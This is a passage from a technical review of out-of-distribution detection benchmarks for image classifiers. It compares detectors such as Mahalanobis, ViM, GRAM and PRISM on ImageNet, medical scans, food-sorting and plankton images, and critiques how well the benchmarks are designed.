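| KNN | 51.9% → 46.6% | 29.2% → 18.5% |

Results improved on both the near and far tests, but the gap between them grew. The proposed explanation is that a far image disrupts processing in the early layers as well as the late ones, while the network processes a near image much like images of the known class it resembles.

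The gap is smallest where overlap with pretraining is greatest. For EVA02-L, which trained on ImageNet-21K labels, the best detectors in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reached 92.7% on SSB-hard and averaged 97.6% on the three far sets. These results are real progress on classes the benchmark defines as unseen, but they provide little evidence about classes that are also absent from pretraining.

### What fine-tuning changes

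Fine-tuning on the known classes can improve both accuracy and near out-of-distribution detection. Fort and colleagues report that fine-tuning past the early stopping point raised accuracy by 2.2 points, the Mahalanobis AUROC by 2.5 and the MSP AUROC by 3.1. The fine-tuned models' far AUROC was about 98% or higher on images of house numbers and textures, but they don't report how it changed during fine-tuning.

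With CLIP, tuning can affect near and far out-of-distribution detection differently. LAPT's near AUROC is 7.5 points higher than NegLabel's, but its far AUROC is 0.6 points lower. This is only a rough indication of the effect of tuning, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned for hard cases. A language model listed the surroundings in a picture of a known class, such as the bamboo and railing behind a panda. An image generator then repainted the picture around those things, guided by a ResNet-50's energy score, until the main object was gone but the setting remained. The researchers made 50,000 such pictures and used them, with an equal number of real ones, to train an extra layer on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. They then used the synthetic pictures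 to adjust the vectors of about half of NegLabel's words.

Near AUROC rose from 75.47% to 77.55% and far AUROC from 94.30% to 96.21%. The near group included ImageNet-O as well as the usual datasets. FPR95 fell by 3 points on near images and almost 9 on far ones. Images designed to be close to the known classes therefore improved detection of far images at least as much as near ones. Some of these designed images may be mislabelled. One synthetic "outlier" is a cheeseburger taken apart into its ingredients, which many people would still call a cheeseburger.

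Li, Jiang and colleagues don't list ID accuracy with these results. Moving the vectors of the added words can't change which known name is most similar to a picture, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. The extra layer changes the picture's own vector, which can change both. None of these experiments reports near AUROC, far AUROC and ID accuracy for the same pretrained model both before and after fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether the three usually rise together.

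## Tests on medical, industrial and field images

The photographs in CIFAR and ImageNet come from the web and show unrelated objects against varied backgrounds. A hospital scanner or a sorting machine produces much more uniform images, often of a few classes that are hard to tell apart. A detector that does well on web photographs may not do well on these images.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) presents three medical benchmarks, each named after the dataset that supplies its known images: MIDOG (tissue samples), PhaKIR (videos of gallbladder operations) and OASIS-3 (brain scans). *ICONIC-444* contains pictures of small objects, mostly food, falling past the camera of an industrial sorting machine. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) uses images of plankton from Daya Bay in China, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*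 (Shah, 2026) uses photographs of apple leaves.

| Test | Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Detectors | Performance on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Dividing cells, lookalikes, other tissue | Other tumour types, human and canine | Cells under different stains | 24 | F1 81.9% |
| PhaKIR | Six surgical instruments, or none | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | 24 | F1 80.1% |
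| OASIS-3 | Healthy brains, Alzheimer's disease | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | Hearts, abdomens | 24 | F1 73.7% |
| ICONIC-444 | 7, 12, 29 or 324 kinds of food | Other food | Non-food, such as glass and stones | 22 | Accuracy 93.2% to 96.4% |
| Plankton | 54 kinds | 26 other kinds | 12 classes of bubbles, particles and fragments | 22 | Accuracy 90.5% to 96.2% |
| Apple leaves | Four diseases, healthy leaves | Flowers | Cars, textures | 6 | Balanced accuracy 91.6% to 94.4% |

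The F1 score for a class counts both the images of that class that the classifier misses and the images it wrongly assigns to that class. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class. ICONIC-444 adds an extreme group of ordinary photographs and a synthetic group that imitates faults such as a broken camera. Han and colleagues use a second far group of CIFAR pictures, house numbers and other standard sets.

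Gutbrod and colleagues test covariate-shifted images separately. In MIDOG, these images show the same tumour type with the same stain as the training images, but come from a different scanner. The researchers want a detector to flag them, because a hospital may not have enough data to train a model that classifies them accurately. In the full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5, a detector should instead accept such images as in-distribution.

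### Are the near images near enough?

Shah treats flowers as near because they look more like leaves than cars do, but the scores did not follow that order. The best practical method had an AUROC of 95.2% on flowers, 93.8% on cars and 94.2% on textures.

For a grower, the more serious mistake is to overlook an unknown disease on an apple leaf, and none of the three sets includes such a disease. Flowers are probably a poor substitute. Shah's network, trained with a sixth class of 1,600 varied photographs, separated flowers from apple leaves with an AUROC of 99.9%, but it may have learned little more than to tell apple leaves from everything else, which wouldn't help it detect a new disease on an apple leaf. A better test would hold out a known disease from training, as Ahmed and Courville recommend, such as rust, which has 1,860 pictures.

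The plankton test comes much closer to this. Its classifier learns three types of one crab-like larva and must flag a fourth. It also learns four types of shrimp-like animal and must flag two others. The known and near images come from the same collection, so a detector can't tell them apart by source. The wheat task in ICONIC-444 is less strict than it sounds, because all 12 wheat varieties are known classes and the near group contains 375 other classes of food, from closely related grains such as rye to coffee and sweets.

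In the medical benchmarks, some OOD images still fit a known class. MIDOG's near groups include dividing cells from other tumours, so the label "dividing cell" is still correct. OASIS-3's near group includes CT scans of people from the same study, with the same diagnoses. Gutbrod and colleagues count such images as near if the setting differs enough to make the classifier unreliable. This rule is sensible for a hospital, but a low score on these images doesn't show that a detector misses new classes.

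The problem is clearest in PhaKIR's far group. One of its two sets has 1,000 pictures of bowel polyps, and only ten show a surgical instrument. For the other 990, the classifier's "no instrument" label is right. This may be one reason many detectors do worse on PhaKIR's far group than on its near group, although most also do badly on the eye operations.

### Detectors that lead on ImageNet

The table gives AUROC for some of the detectors that Gutbrod and colleagues tested.

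| Detector | MIDOG near | MIDOG far | PhaKIR near | PhaKIR far | OASIS-3 near | OASIS-3 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 91.84% | 100.00% | 97.11% | 98.50% | 99.46% | 100.00% |
| ViM | 62.67% | 84.78% | 81.14% | 55.34% | 98.40% | 100.00% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.21% | 90.91% | 76.48% | 51.47% | 96.15% | 100.00% |
| KNN | 61.63% | 90.18% | 55.44% | 37.75% | 97.66% | 100.00% |
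| SCALE | 55.71% | 82.03% | 38.97% | 46.83% | 84.32% | 98.23% |
| MSP | 55.90% | 80.91% | 50.16% | 32.51% | 53.50% | 78.45% |

SCALE and ASH do very well on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but rank only 10th and 12th of 24 by average near AUROC in these tests. The plain Mahalanobis score ranks fourth, although its near AUROC on ImageNet with that network is close to chance.

One reason is that the classifiers can be more confident about unseen images than about known ones. The PhaKIR classifier's average confidence is 79% when it labels a known image "grasper", but 94% when it gives the same label to images of robotic instruments from pig surgery. On that set, the MSP has an AUROC of 34.61%, well below chance, while the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 94.81%.

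The known test sets are small, with 251 images for MIDOG, 427 for PhaKIR and 181 for OASIS-3. All the PhaKIR images come from a single operation. Small differences between detectors therefore mean little, but the gap between the MSP and the Mahalanobis score on PhaKIR and OASIS-3 is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Detectors that use features also lead on food and plankton. The food scores below are averages over four tasks and two networks.

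| Detector | Food near | Food far | Food extreme | Plankton near | Bubbles and particles | Standard far sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 85.53% | 93.57% | 97.12% | 96.26% | 97.57% | 99.97% |
| KNN | 84.32% | 92.47% | 96.32% | 94.85% | 95.17% | 98.13% |
| Mahalanobis | 82.33% | 87.75% | 92.19% | 93.40% | 96.67% | 99.98% |
| ReAct | 81.04% | 87.41% | 82.04% | 93.72% | 92.55% | 83.77% |
| MSP | 79.90% | 85.90% | 81.02% | 94.41% | 93.54% | 87.58% |
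| Energy | 77.59% | 84.65% | 69.26% | 94.73% | 87.53% | 94.05% |

GRAM, which Han and colleagues did not test, is the best detector in every ICONIC-444 group, with 88.13% on near, 94.03% on far, 99.99% on extreme and 99.88% on synthetic images. By contrast, the energy score does worse on holiday scenes and house plants, which look nothing like the known classes, than on other food.

The plankton scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Han and colleagues trained nine networks and list each detector's result on the network where it did best, chosen separately for the near and far tests. Energy's near score, for example, comes from a DenseNet and its far scores from a vision transformer, but a real system would have to use one network for both.

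### New tumour or new scanner?

The multi-layer Mahalanobis score performs best on the medical benchmarks, but it has an advantage because it uses OOD images to set the weight of each layer. Gutbrod and colleagues took these from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, though they used different images for the two purposes.

The detector also responds mainly to the scanner and the staining. *OpenMIBOOD* divides MIDOG's near images into seven groups. Five differ from the known images in scanner or preparation as well as in tumour type, and AUROC is between 98.95% and 99.71% on these. The other two come from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure as the known images, and AUROC drops to 71.50% and 73.78% on them. To catch 95% of the images in those two groups, the detector would have to flag 84% and 87% of the known images.

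Those two results are still the best of the 24 detectors. But the same detector reaches 98.56% and 99.82% on known tumours from other scanners, so its high average reflects its ability to detect different equipment more than its ability to detect unfamiliar disease. A hospital would benefit from a warning that the scanner has changed, but it shouldn't expect the same detector to notice an unfamiliar tumour on the usual scanner.

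### How rankings change between fields

In a study of multi-layer features, Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors on natural, medical and industrial images. When they fitted layer weights for a multi-layer Mahalanobis score, early layers mattered most for some MIDOG shifts, middle layers for PhaKIR and later layers for ImageNet.

Their own detector, PRISM, needs no such weights. It averages each layer's activations over the whole picture, scales the result to length one, and joins the layers into a single vector. It then finds the 512 directions in which the known training images vary most. Write $D(x)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions, and $R(x)$ for the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside them:

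$$S_{\text{PRISM}}(x) = -D(x)\,R(x)$$

Of the two parts, $D$ alone has the higher AUROC on ImageNet, at 89.94% compared with 76.39% for $R$ alone. On the medical benchmarks, $R$ scores higher, at 95.72% compared with 91.42% for $D$.

The next table gives average AUROC over the near, far and extreme groups.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 89.96% | 94.86% | 96.56% |
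| Mahalanobis | 89.83% | 83.51% | 95.31% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 88.62% | 62.87% | 92.02% |
| KNN | 85.64% | 75.52% | 92.47% |
| GRAM | 85.61% | 75.12% | 97.55% |
| MSP | 77.94% | 57.82% | 73.06% |
| SCALE | 69.02% | 66.52% | 75.54% |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 54.41% | 98.41% | 93.81% |

GRAM ranks first on industrial images but tenth on medical ones. The multi-layer Mahalanobis score ranks first on medical images and 20th on ImageNet. PRISM ranks first or second in all three columns. However, its developers also created ICONIC-444, so a test by another team on images from a new field would be stronger evidence.

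The table's ImageNet column conflicts with the ResNet-50 results in OpenOOD v1.5. In the table, the plain Mahalanobis score does well everywhere and SCALE does poorly everywhere. If the OpenOOD results are used for ImageNet instead, the ranking nearly reverses between ImageNet and the medical images.

### The number of known classes

The number of classes may explain some of the apparent difference between fields. The table lists the medical and industrial tasks from the same study by the size of their known set.

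| Task | Known classes | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | 2 | 65.83% | 98.73% | 83.66% |
| MIDOG | 3 | 66.54% | 78.14% | 51.30% |
| PhaKIR | 7 | 32.94% | 73.66% | 53.65% |
| Almonds | 7 | 64.50% | 97.00% | 93.11% |
| Wheat | 12 | 26.11% | 98.64% | 85.55% |
| Seeds and kernels | 29 | 84.35% | 96.65% | 97.32% |
| All undamaged food | 324 | 94.09% | 88.96% | 92.10% |

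The wheat test and the test on the full range of food use the same camera, lighting and network design, yet energy rises from far below chance on wheat to 94% on the full range, while the plain Mahalanobis score loses almost ten points. The wheat classifier labels about 95% of its known images correctly, so poor classification doesn't explain energy's failure on wheat. Energy may fail there because a network trained only on wheat relies on a few cues, such as colour and length, and a piece of glass can have more extreme values of those cues than any grain.

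The relative Mahalanobis score may do worse with few classes because of how it is calculated. It subtracts the distance to a background distribution with covariance $\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B$, where $B$ describes how the class averages spread around the overall average. With $K$ classes, $B$ has at most $K-1$ independent directions, and the subtraction cancels everything else. ImageNet-1K leaves up to 999 directions, but OASIS-3 leaves only one, which separates healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease. The score therefore cannot detect a stroke that changes the features only in other directions. In Gutbrod and colleagues' results, the plain score reaches 94.65% on stroke patients and the relative score 58.88%.

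The plain score beats the relative score by 4 to 27 points on all five of these tasks with 12 classes or fewer, and does worse on the two with more classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the relative score is 1.7 points ahead on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

### Accuracy and detection in the field

Shah's ordinary apple-leaf classifier had a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. Outlier exposure left this almost unchanged at 93.6% and gave an AUROC of 82.6% on flowers. Fine-tuning with the energy score gave a higher AUROC on flowers, 95.2%, but lowered balanced accuracy to 92.3%. WOODS, which trains on an unlabelled mixture of leaves and outliers, had a balanced accuracy of 91.6% and an AUROC of only 76.2% on flowers. In an early run with badly chosen settings, WOODS reduced accuracy by 20%, so its effect on accuracy can depend heavily on tuning.

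The size of the detection gains is uncertain because Shah gives the ordinary classifier's AUROC on flowers as 0.415 in one place and 0.58 in another. The two figures add up to almost one, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score. Energy fine-tuning has a much higher AUROC than either figure.

Han and colleagues found that more accurate plankton classifiers also tended to be better at detecting out-of-distribution images. Across four architectures and five detectors, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.667 for unseen plankton and 0.609 for bubbles and particles. For the standard far sets it was 0.248, which was not statistically significant.

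These correlations are weak support for a general link, because the 20 points in each come from only four architectures. Two rankings of four networks would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The correlations may also largely reflect one weak network, a vision transformer trained from scratch, which had an accuracy of 90.5% while the other three had accuracies between 94.9% and 96.2%.

### Stricter thresholds

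On a food-sorting line, the usual FPR95 threshold discards 5% of the good product. *ICONIC-444* therefore also reports FPR99, the share of unseen objects that the detector accepts when it keeps 99% of the known ones. With this stricter requirement, the share of other foods that GRAM accepts rises from 36% to 55%, and the share of non-food objects from 20% to 37%. For ViM on plankton, the share of unseen kinds accepted rises even more, from 23% to 64%.

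Detection was also far worse for some individual classes than on average. In the almond task, even at the looser 95% threshold, GRAM accepted 93% of rye flakes and 79% of blanched peanuts, which look somewhat like almond products. It also accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.
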